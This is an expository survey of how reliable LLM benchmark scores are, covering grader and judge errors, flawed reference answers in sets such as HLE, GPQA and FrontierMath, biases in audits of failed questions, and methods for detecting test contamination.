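Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, examined the marking of Omni-MATH, the collection of 4,428 olympiad problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The resulting version, Omni-MATH-2, has edits to 647 problems and labels 247 as unsuitable for exact marking. Of these, 115 ask for a proof, 61 involve an image, 54 ask for an estimate, and 25 are duplicates or otherwise unusable. (A few have more than one label.)

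Automatic judges handle such problems badly. One problem is to find the perimeter of a figure that the dataset doesn't include. GPT-5's response was that the figure was missing, and the judge marked it wrong because the expected answer was 23. Another problem requires an estimate and awards points for closeness. GPT-5's estimate was 143,498 and the true value was 130,348, which would have earned 18.44 points in the contest, but the judge gave it no credit.

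The team then ran five models on the 4,181 remaining problems and had two judges mark every answer. Omni-Judge is a small model that the makers of Omni-MATH trained for this purpose. The other judge was GPT-5 mini, with a prompt adapted from the one used for Humanity's Last Exam. Both could see the reference answers. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | Marked by GPT-5 mini | Marked by Omni-Judge | Difference |
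|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.93 | 83.43 | −6.50 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.87 | 86.99 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 84.53 | 83.47 | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.95 | 77.45 | −5.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.29 | 74.93 | −4.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first when GPT-5 mini is the judge and third when Omni-Judge is. The choice of judge matters most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points lower with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored about four points higher.

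To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements about GPT-5's answers. They set aside 14 cases in which the problem or its reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 in the cone problem. The 96.4% is Omni-Judge's error rate on disagreements, not overall, since the two judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. The audit would not have found errors that both judges made.

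The two judges disagreed on 8% of GPT-5's answers, but its totals differ by only one point because the disagreements went in both directions and largely cancelled out. A researcher who checked only these totals would have concluded that the judges were interchangeable, which is badly wrong for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-5 mini made a different kind of mistake when it followed its instruction to trust the reference answer and marked a correct response wrong. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5's response described all of them correctly.

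### What a correct final answer leaves out

Another problem in the set shows how a model can reach a correct answer without a proof. It asks for a permutation a₁, …, aₙ of the numbers 1 to n that minimizes the sum of min(aᵢ, 2i − 1). GPT-5 correctly gave the minimum as n(n + 1)/3, rounded up, and included an argument. But a model could also get full marks by trying every permutation for n from 1 to 6, finding the minima 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and 14, and guessing the formula from them. The grader does not check the difficult part, which is proving that no permutation gives a smaller sum than the formula for any n.

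Scores from early 2025 suggest that the gap between finding answers and proving them was once very wide. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 could already solve most AIME problems, but *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best model available before the 2025 USAMO, the proof contest that follows AIME, scored just under 5% on it. This comparison overstates the gap because USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems. That summer, the best models that Balunovic and colleagues tested scored just under 40% on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

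These results are now out of date. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Some other models still do worse on proofs than on final answers. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78.3% on MathArena's final-answer contests but scored 47.0% on the USAMO, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 85.8% and 74.4%. A high final-answer score is still weak evidence that a model can write a sound proof.

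### Marking proofs

Contests usually don't publish their marking schemes, so MathArena's experts write their own, with points for partial progress. For the 2025 contests, they removed the models' names, and two people independently marked each solution and explained their marks. The team has also submitted models' solutions to contests' own judges. The jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition in Hungary marked one set without knowing that a model had written it. The judges of the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest, knew they were marking a model's work and gave 86% to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in a system designed for proofs. That score would have placed it among the top three contestants.

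Human marking is slow, so for the 2026 USAMO a panel of three language models marked the proofs first. People then reviewed every solution. The table compares the final marks with those of the panel and its members, in per cent:

| Marked by | Proofs by GPT-5.4 | Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, then human review (final mark) | 95.2 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
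| Panel alone | 95.2 | 73.8 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8 | 74.4 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8 | 80.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview alone | 95.2 | 85.7 | 66.1 |

The panel was within one point of the final marks for all three models. This may be partly because the reviewers started from existing marks. Two of the judges were much too generous on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave its own proofs 11 points too many, which looks like the self-preference that other studies have found in model judges. But it gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 19 points too many, so its larger problem was missing errors. Generous marking also makes models look more alike. The gap between these two models is 27 points after human review and 20 points in Gemini's marking.

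A proof's mark reflects only its correctness and completeness. The human judges consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than other models', but this does not affect the score. The exam also has too few problems, only six, to rank models reliably, and the MathArena team uses its proof contests only to follow the field's progress.

A computer can check a proof in Lean without a judge, but such proofs are far harder for models to write. On ArXivLean, a MathArena set of 41 statements from recent research papers, GPT-5.5 proved 17% of them.

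### Which methods each format allows

Majority voting needs a program that can group matching answers. This is easy for letters and integers, but other exact answers need the same equivalence check that the grader uses. Suppose a model attempts the cone problem seven times and writes 1/2 + √93/6 twice, (3 + √93)/6 twice and the same wrong number three times. A program that compares text will submit the wrong number by three votes to two, while one that compares values will submit the right answer by four votes to three.

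On multiple-choice questions, a vote always produces a result, but wrong answers can fall on only three options, so they agree more often than wrong integers do. A model that favours the letter A will favour it in every sample, and voting can't correct an error that most samples share. Shuffling the options between samples prevents this, because the preferred letter then stands for a different option each time. *Bits or permutations?* treats averaging over option orders as a test-time method that competes with other uses of a small model's computing budget.

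Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, so a program can't count matching proofs as votes. A method that produces many proofs needs a judge to choose one, and the judge has no reference answer to compare them with. If the judge tends to overlook errors, as two of the three USAMO judges did, more attempts also give it more faulty proofs that look convincing.

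## Flawed questions and wrong reference answers

Even a perfect grader will reject a correct answer if the reference answer is wrong. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) describes four distant stars and asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two of the stars. The reference answer was −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The reference solution had the right formula but an error in the final arithmetic. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct value, 2 − √2, and got no credit. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, list this among 194 flawed questions they found in six physics benchmarks.

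Other questions omit information needed to solve them. One in the same audit lists three options for an electron's time of flight but gives neither a distance nor a speed.

### The ceiling that errors impose

Let f be the share of flawed questions in a set, s the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and m the rate at which it matches the reference answer on the flawed ones. Then

score = (1 − f)s + fm.

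Suppose 8% of the questions in a four-option set are flawed. A model answers 98% of the sound questions correctly and matches the reference answer on 25% of the flawed ones, the rate expected from guessing. Its score is 0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.25, or about 92%. A model that answered every sound question correctly, with the same match rate on the flawed ones, would score 94%. Of the 7.8 points the first model loses, 6 come from flawed questions and 1.8 from errors on sound questions. A test-time method that corrected half of those errors would therefore add less than one point.

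The value of m depends on the format and the kind of mistake. On exact-answer questions, a model rarely matches a wrong reference answer by chance, so m is often close to zero and the ceiling close to 1 − f. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which two models attempted 20 Lean theorem statements that were impossible to prove as written. Both scored zero, and after the statements were corrected, one proved three and the other two. Flaws can also raise scores, for example when a Lean statement is weaker than the theorem it should express and so easier to prove. A benchmark with both kinds of flaw can have a plausible total score even though many individual questions are scored wrongly.

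David Rein, GPQA's first author, argues in his NYU post that a benchmark with many errors is still useful for scores below the ceiling those errors create. Expert agreement was 74% across all the questions collected for GPQA, so up to 26% of them may be flawed. A rise from 40% to 60% would still mean that a model has learned more science, provided that models learn to answer the good questions before they learn to match the reference answers to the flawed ones. Rein considers it more important that a benchmark measures the intended skill, and he thinks that some ways of producing cleaner questions, such as scraping them from the internet, sacrifice this.

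According to Rein, gains above the ceiling increasingly reflect a model's ability to predict the writers' mistakes. One GPQA question about quantum computing misuses a technical term and has a wrong coefficient in its correct option. The first expert validator still accepted the writer's answer, and a physicist who later contacted Rein could also tell which option the writer meant. A model can also infer the intended option, which raises m. Rein's threshold of 74% is slightly too low for a multiple-choice test, because a model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the flawed quarter would score about 80% without any insight into the writers' mistakes.

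### How many GPQA Diamond questions are flawed

Nobody has precisely measured how many of Diamond's 198 questions are sound. Rein puts the share between 74% and 100%. He expects it to be near the top, because an expert would rarely reach a wrong reference answer by accident, but he calls this an intuition. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts marked seven of the 198 questions, or 3.5%, as unreliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched for questions that strong models tend to miss and flagged six of 165, though those six may have very tempting wrong options rather than errors.

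High scores limit how many questions are likely to be flawed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45% in Vals AI's runs. If 8% of the questions were flawed, it would have had to match the reference answer on at least 43% of them, well above chance. If 3.5% were flawed and the match rate on those (m) were 25%, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score 97.4%, about four questions more than Gemini.

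### Humanity's Last Exam, question by question

HLE has far more errors, partly because its makers kept questions that models had failed. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. The team works at Alibaba, and the models the team tested include Alibaba's own Qwen models.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged whether each question was well posed and its answer correct. Several language models also attempted it eight times, and the team's own experts then decided whether it passed. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. In the second stage, two groups of specialists independently proposed repairs that kept the purpose of the question, and models suggested others. The experts then chose or combined these proposals, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remained uncertain because the experts disagreed, the question depended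 on unusual assumptions, or the team lacked the necessary knowledge.

Fewer than 73% of HLE's questions may be flawed, because an uncertain question may be perfectly good and some repairs changed only the worked solution, which graders ignore. The score changes give a better estimate of the flawed share. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30.1 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 7.9 points on the whole text-only set. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 7.9/30.1, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Any flawed questions among the uncertain ones would add to this share.

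Scores on the full set mostly rose by 7 to 10 points. The table shows four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

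The third column of scores roughly measures m. Models matched the original reference answer on 8–20% of the faulty questions, so they sometimes got the mark even when the reference answer was wrong. The repairs also made models look less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28, which suggests that in many cases it had been confident and right.

Repairing a question can take considerable judgement. One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. It asks what share of the drafted tokens is accepted when both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two steps. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value, though an engineer could reasonably defend the original answer.

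### FrontierMath version 2

FrontierMath also had many flawed problems, even though they came from professional mathematicians and went through review. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version of June 12 fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% had errors.

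Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed broadly the same. It also reports that earlier human reviews had found errors in only about one in 20 problems.

The corrections change the meaning of some older results. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the total share of FrontierMath problems solved would stay below 70% even with further attempts, and it treated this as a limit on the models. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect model could not have scored much more than 67%, because guesses rarely succeed on the benchmark.

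### The physics audit

The HLE-Verified team left about two-thirds of the suspect physics questions uncertain, one of the highest shares of any subject. The audit by Ansari and colleagues, led from Yale and published in September 2026, used physicists from the relevant subfields.

The team used three benchmarks based on existing exercises (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) and three written by experts (the physics part of HLE, CMT-Benchmark on condensed matter theory, and CritPt). Reviewers classified each apparent failure as a benchmark error if the question or reference answer was flawed, a grader error if the evaluator had rejected a correct answer, or a model error only if neither applied.

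In one grader error, PHYBench's evaluator, which compares the form of two expressions, gave zero to an answer equal to the reference answer, even on a scale that allows partial credit. In the question, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second, and both are about 0.136P.

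The table gives the number of cases in each category and GPT-5.6-Sol's percentage scores before and after the audit. The team had no grader decisions for individual questions in the last two sets.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before → after | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 |
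| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 |
| HLE physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | – | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 |
| CritPt | 21 | – | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases were model errors. Ansari and colleagues conclude that leading models can now solve most well-posed physics problems with definite answers, but they don't extend this to research. They tried similar systems on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the systems fully solved none of them.

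### Auditing only the failures

On the first four benchmarks in the table, the reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. For HLE physics, they saw 98 questions that the model had failed on every attempt, with up to five attempts per question. The team removed 86 of these and kept all 104 questions that the model had passed, without checking whether any of those passes were undeserved.

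In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 20 are flawed. A model solves 60 of the 80 sound questions and happens to match the reference answer on five of the flawed ones, so it scores 65%. A full audit would remove all 20 flawed questions, and the model would score 60 out of 80, or 75%. Auditing only the questions the model got wrong would remove just 15 flawed questions, and the model would score 65 out of 85, or 76.5%.

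Mistakes by the reviewers matter more. Suppose they wrongly reject a quarter of the sound questions they review. In a full audit, they would remove 15 that the model had solved and five that it had failed, and the score would still be 75%. If they reviewed only the questions the model had failed, they would remove only those five, and the score would rise to 65 out of 80, or 81%. In an audit of failures, every sound question removed by mistake raises the score.

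Such mistakes are plausible here. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 HLE questions and disagreed on 24, including 13 on which one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third review settled these disagreements, but the other 14 questions had only one reviewer. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before deciding.

The model's score on HLE physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit only because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The published scores correspond to about 95.5 correct answers before the audit and about 91.2 after it. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, by contrast, the number of correct answers rose from 26.5 to 78.5 and from 13 to 70, respectively, because a better grader accepted answers that the old one had rejected.

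Despite this, the HLE result still has value, because broken questions should be removed. If the 13 most contested questions had stayed in and the model had failed them all, it would still have scored at least 71%. The true figure is probably somewhat below 78.7% and far above 47.3%.

The choice of questions also favours GPT-5.6-Sol over other models. The audit removed flawed questions that had lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score, but not those that had lowered only its competitors' scores. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 on HLE physics grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points, although chance could explain a difference of that size on 116 questions.

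In *SciCode-Verified* (2026), Hu, Deng and colleagues used a cleaner design to study SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems. They audited every test problem, tightened tests that were too lenient, and ran 12 models on the original and corrected versions of the same 64 problems. Accuracy on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. Of the 262 defects they corrected, 192 had caused correct solutions to fail and only eight had made tests too lenient. If physics questions are similar, probably few of the passes that the Yale team didn't review were undeserved.

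### CritPt and the auditors' own answers

Specialists reviewed CritPt questions whether or not the model had failed them, so the audit avoids the bias towards failures. Its weakness is that the new reference answers are each reviewer's own solutions to the assigned problems, because CritPt's official answers are private. The team found specialists for only 56 of the 70 problems. They repaired 19, usually by adding a missing assumption, and dropped two.

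One problem originally asked for the energy of a magnetic model without saying whether its formula used Pauli matrices or spin operators. Physicists use both conventions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The repaired version gives the formula in full.

The repairs explain little of the increase in the score. With the original wording, the auditors marked GPT-5.6-Sol at 82.6% on the 56 problems, while Artificial Analysis reported 32.3% on all 70. The missing problems can't account for this gap. A score of 32.3% on 70 problems is about 23 correct answers, and 82.6% on 56 is about 46, so the two evaluations must have differed on at least 23 problems. Some of the difference may come from the tools available to the model, and the rest must come from the reference answers, the marking or chance. Outsiders can't tell which reference answers are right while the official ones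 remain private.

Anthropic's results give some independent support for a high score. According to Ansari and colleagues, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. Anthropic used a different judge and different corrections, but it has an interest in high scores for its own model. The safest conclusion is that 32.3% is much too low. The 87.5% figure depends on answers that, for most problems, only one specialist derived.

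### When models help to find the errors

Checking hundreds of research-level questions by hand is slow, and reviewers miss errors. The reported share of flawed FrontierMath problems rose from 5% to 42%, which suggests that models can help find many errors that people overlook. But a model can expose a wrong reference answer only by giving a different one. If models make the same mistake as the question's writer, nobody flags the question, and the models keep getting credit for a wrong answer.

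The opposite mistake is to trust models that agree with each other. One HLE question concerns a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol wrongly applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed. The rule describes a system at a single moment, but the fragments can land at different times. The physicists kept the question and concluded that the model was wrong. A checker that relied on agreement between attempts would have suspected the reference answer, and a less careful reviewer might have been persuaded by the model's fluent solution and changed it. Both kinds of mistake raise scores on the corrected set.

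Reviewers can also use statistics to choose which questions to check. Models with high total scores should do better on any given question than models with low ones, so a question may be flawed if scores on it correlate negatively with total scores. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, and human experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions, depending on the benchmark.

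Land and Bikel extend the item response model that MathArena uses. Their version is

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ, b and a are again the model's ability and the question's difficulty and discrimination. The new terms are c, the chance that a very weak model matches the reference answer, and d, the chance that an extremely strong one does. For each question they fit the formula twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models are moving away from the reference answer, which is a sign that it is wrong.

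Of the 200 questions that looked most suspicious based on 114 models' responses to seven benchmarks, 95% had wrong labels. However, the labels used to check this came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, so the figure measures agreement between two methods that both rely on models. On GPQA, where this kind of check was too unreliable, Land and Bikel assumed that all the reference answers were correct.

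The HLE repairs may also contain some of this bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 47.5% on the changed questions but only 36.4% on the full revised set. These scores are consistent with two explanations and can't be used to tell them apart. The original filter may have let easy questions through because their reference answers were wrong, so models could be marked correct on them after the repair. Alternatively, some repaired answers may lean towards what models tend to say.

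### When errors cancel and when they don't

Researchers often assume that errors don't matter for comparisons. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how honestly models explain their reasoning, argues that 12 models facing the same questions also face the same label errors, so relative comparisons are unaffected. The ceiling formula shows when this is true. The difference between two models' scores is

(1 − f)(s₁ − s₂) + f(m₁ − m₂).

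If both models match the flawed reference answers equally often, the second term is zero, and the errors shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − f without changing the order. If m differs between the models, the order can change. If one model is two points better on the sound questions and 8% of questions are flawed, the weaker model would need to match 23 percentage points more of the wrong answers to catch up. With 26% flawed, the share estimated for HLE, six points would be enough. The rates at which models in the HLE audit matched wrong answers differed by up to 12 points.

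The order of the seven models on HLE stayed the same after the repairs, but some gaps became much smaller. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 points to 1.8. On SciCode, Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth in the number of complete problems solved, although its original lead was only one problem and Hu and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between single runs.

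Prior exposure to the questions can make m unusually high for one model. Land and Bikel examined reward models, which score other models' answers, on benchmarks that label the preferred response. Skywork-Reward V2 matched 78% of the labels that their method had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them.

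Exposure is less likely to distort a comparison of two test-time methods on one model, but a method can change m as well as s. Suppose majority voting raises s, the model's accuracy on sound questions, from 80% to 90%. On the flawed questions, single attempts sometimes match the wrong reference answer by chance, while voting selects the model's most common answer, so m falls from 25% to 10%. If 8% of the questions are flawed, the score rises from 75.6% to 83.6%. The measured gain is eight points, but the gain on sound questions is ten.

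## Contamination: when models have seen the questions

A model that has already met a question may give the reference answer without working it out. Contamination is any exposure of this kind, to the questions, the answers or close variants, before or during the test. It happens in four main ways:

- The model's training text includes the question, often with a worked solution.
- The question is new, but a very similar one was already online.
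- Developers use the benchmark to tune a model's settings or to choose which version to release.
- The model searches the web during the test and finds the answer.

Tuning and selection can inflate a score even if no question enters the training data. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a 50% chance on every question of a 30-question contest, and tests each version once. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about nine points, and the best of the ten scores will be about 64% on average. Publishing that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about 14 points. The same thing happens when researchers try several settings of a test-time method on AIME 2024 and report only the best result. Balunovic and colleagues count such tuning as contamination, but they did not measure how much it adds to real scores.

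### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the questions in the training text. To filter GPT-3's training data, OpenAI searched for documents that shared a run of 13 words with a test question. A public tool, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, searches open training collections for benchmark text. Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models because the companies keep it private.

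Exact matching also misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a benchmark question in different words. A program first found passages with similar meaning, and a language model then judged whether they were duplicates. They found duplicates of 76% of the problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The training data also contained exact copies of test questions, including at least 49.5% of those in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The study did not cover AIME or GPQA.

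Finding a benchmark question in a model's training data doesn't show how much it raised the model's score. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest had 344 million parameters, so a much larger commercial model may need far fewer copies for the same gain.

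### AIME 2024 compared with AIME 2025

When training data is private, outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen the questions. The MathArena team did this for AIME 2024 by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on AIME 2025, using human contestants' scores to adjust for the difference in difficulty.

For example, suppose a contestant at the 90th percentile scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scores 50% on the 2025 exam should score about 60% on the 2024 exam. If it scores 75%, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 15 points. The excess was 10 to 20 points for many models and about 40 for QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 33.3% on AIME 2025. Balunovic and colleagues attribute the much smaller gap on HMMT to the contest being less prominent and therefore less likely to be in training sets.

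The method assumes that an exam that is easier for students is easier for models to the same degree. It also relies on only 30 questions a year, so a model that scores 50% on AIME 2025 has a margin of error of about nine points, and an excess of ten points is weak evidence about a single model. An excess across many models is stronger evidence, although they all answered the same questions and would all have benefited if the 2024 exam happened to suit models. An excess of 40 points is hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to the questions. The comparison can't show whether that exposure came from training or from tuning.

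Similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems were already online too. All eight were among the first ten questions on their papers, so they probably made little difference to models that solve such questions anyway, but they may matter more for weak models. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 20% on AIME 2025, equivalent to six questions, so familiar questions could in principle account for its whole score. However, it also scored 11.7% on HMMT, where the team found only one similar problem.

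### Completing a question from its opening

Another test gives the model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can write the rest. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model wrote the rest of the question exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

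The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three models completed word for word when given the first 60% of the text. AMC is a set of 83 problems from the contest that precedes AIME, and LiveMathBench is a set from May 2025.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
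| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.0% on the newer LiveMathBench. This gap makes it very unlikely that the model was just good at guessing how contest problems end.

Some endings are easy to guess, though. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, even Llama completed 10% of them. A model's completion rate therefore needs to be compared with its rate on new questions or with another model's rate. A low rate doesn't rule out contamination, because a model may remember an answer or a solution method without the exact wording of the question.

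Other detection methods look for statistical signs of exposure in a model's responses. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) exposed models to half the questions in each benchmark, then tested whether ten such methods could tell the two halves apart. It reports that reinforcement learning, a standard step in training reasoning models, hides the contamination.

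### Why random rewards seemed to work

The completion results cast doubt on several findings about reinforcement learning. In the usual setup for mathematics, a model attempts a question several times, a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. Researchers had found that Qwen models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, rewards decided by a coin toss noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, and so did rewards for certain wrong answers. Neither helped Llama much, and both eventually made it worse.

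Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which limits how far a token's probability can move before a correction applies. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes in the two directions tend to cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever applies, and it pushes the probability back up. Random rewards therefore make tokens that were already very likely even more likely, and on a memorised question those tokens often give the right answer.

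The team then trained the models on arithmetic expressions that a program had just generated, so the expressions could not have been in the models' original training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these expressions, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500.

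That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment. The arithmetic problems were new, but unlike MATH-500 problems they also had long decimal answers, and the team had to replace the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. The proposed mechanism also depends on the model's confidence, which can come from understanding a problem well rather than having seen it before. A better test would use random rewards on new contest problems of similar difficulty. The standard chat format also lowered the Qwen base models' scores, and much of the gain from training only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its performance without that format.

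Several other training methods, which reward a model for confidence or for agreement among its answers to the same question, also have large reported gains on Qwen2.5. According to Wu and colleagues, these gains do not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Results reported only for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 are therefore weak evidence that a method teaches reasoning.

### Rewriting the questions

Changing the numbers in a question should reveal whether a model has memorised its answer. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. For each original question, a language model writes a template with slots for the quantities, a program that picks valid values and another program that computes the answer. The team uses the answer program for new versions only if it reproduces the original answer.

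One AIME 2024 problem involves a triangle ABC with a circumscribed circle of radius R = 13 and an inscribed circle of radius r = 6. The line from A to the centre of the inscribed circle is perpendicular to the line joining the two centres, and the task is to find AB · AC. The answer is 6Rr, or 468. One new version is in Spanish and changes the radii to 89 and 22, which makes the answer 11,748.

Sixteen models attempted each question five times. Six auditors with PhDs solved the AIME and Beyond-AIME items independently and accepted all of them. Beyond-AIME is a set at least as hard as AIME's hardest problems but much less widely used. The scores are averages over the 16 models, in per cent:

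| Question set | Originals | Variants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |
| GPQA Diamond | 79.27 | 79.42 | +0.15 |

All 16 models scored lower on the new versions of the questions from both AIME years. The drops varied enough to change the ranking. On AIME 2024, GLM-4.6 fell from joint fourth to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drops to the models' familiarity with the original questions. They found no drop on questions that were easy (GSM8K) or little used (Beyond-AIME), and found that scores fell twice as much on the older AIME as on the newer one.

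The new versions may also be harder. One original problem concerns rotations of an octagon with coloured corners, and its variant uses a 12-sided polygon. Gemini 3 Pro solved the original but failed the variant. The variant requires cases with up to six corners of one colour instead of four, so a model that had seen neither problem might also find it harder. The Beyond-AIME result shows that rewriting doesn't make every hard set harder, but it can't rule this out for the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Variants written by two other models produced similar drops, though they were based on the same 30 problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that rewriting a contest held after every model's training data ends would be a stronger test. If familiarity is the cause, scores should not fall when that contest is rewritten.

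Even so, VeRA and the comparison with human scores have different weaknesses, and both suggest that many models' AIME 2024 scores were more than ten points too high.

### What the GPQA result can show

The average score on GPQA Diamond barely changed between the 198 original questions and their 871 variants, though individual models' scores changed by −2.3 to +3.5 points. The average would probably have fallen if the models had relied heavily on remembering the exact questions, so the result is some evidence that they did not.

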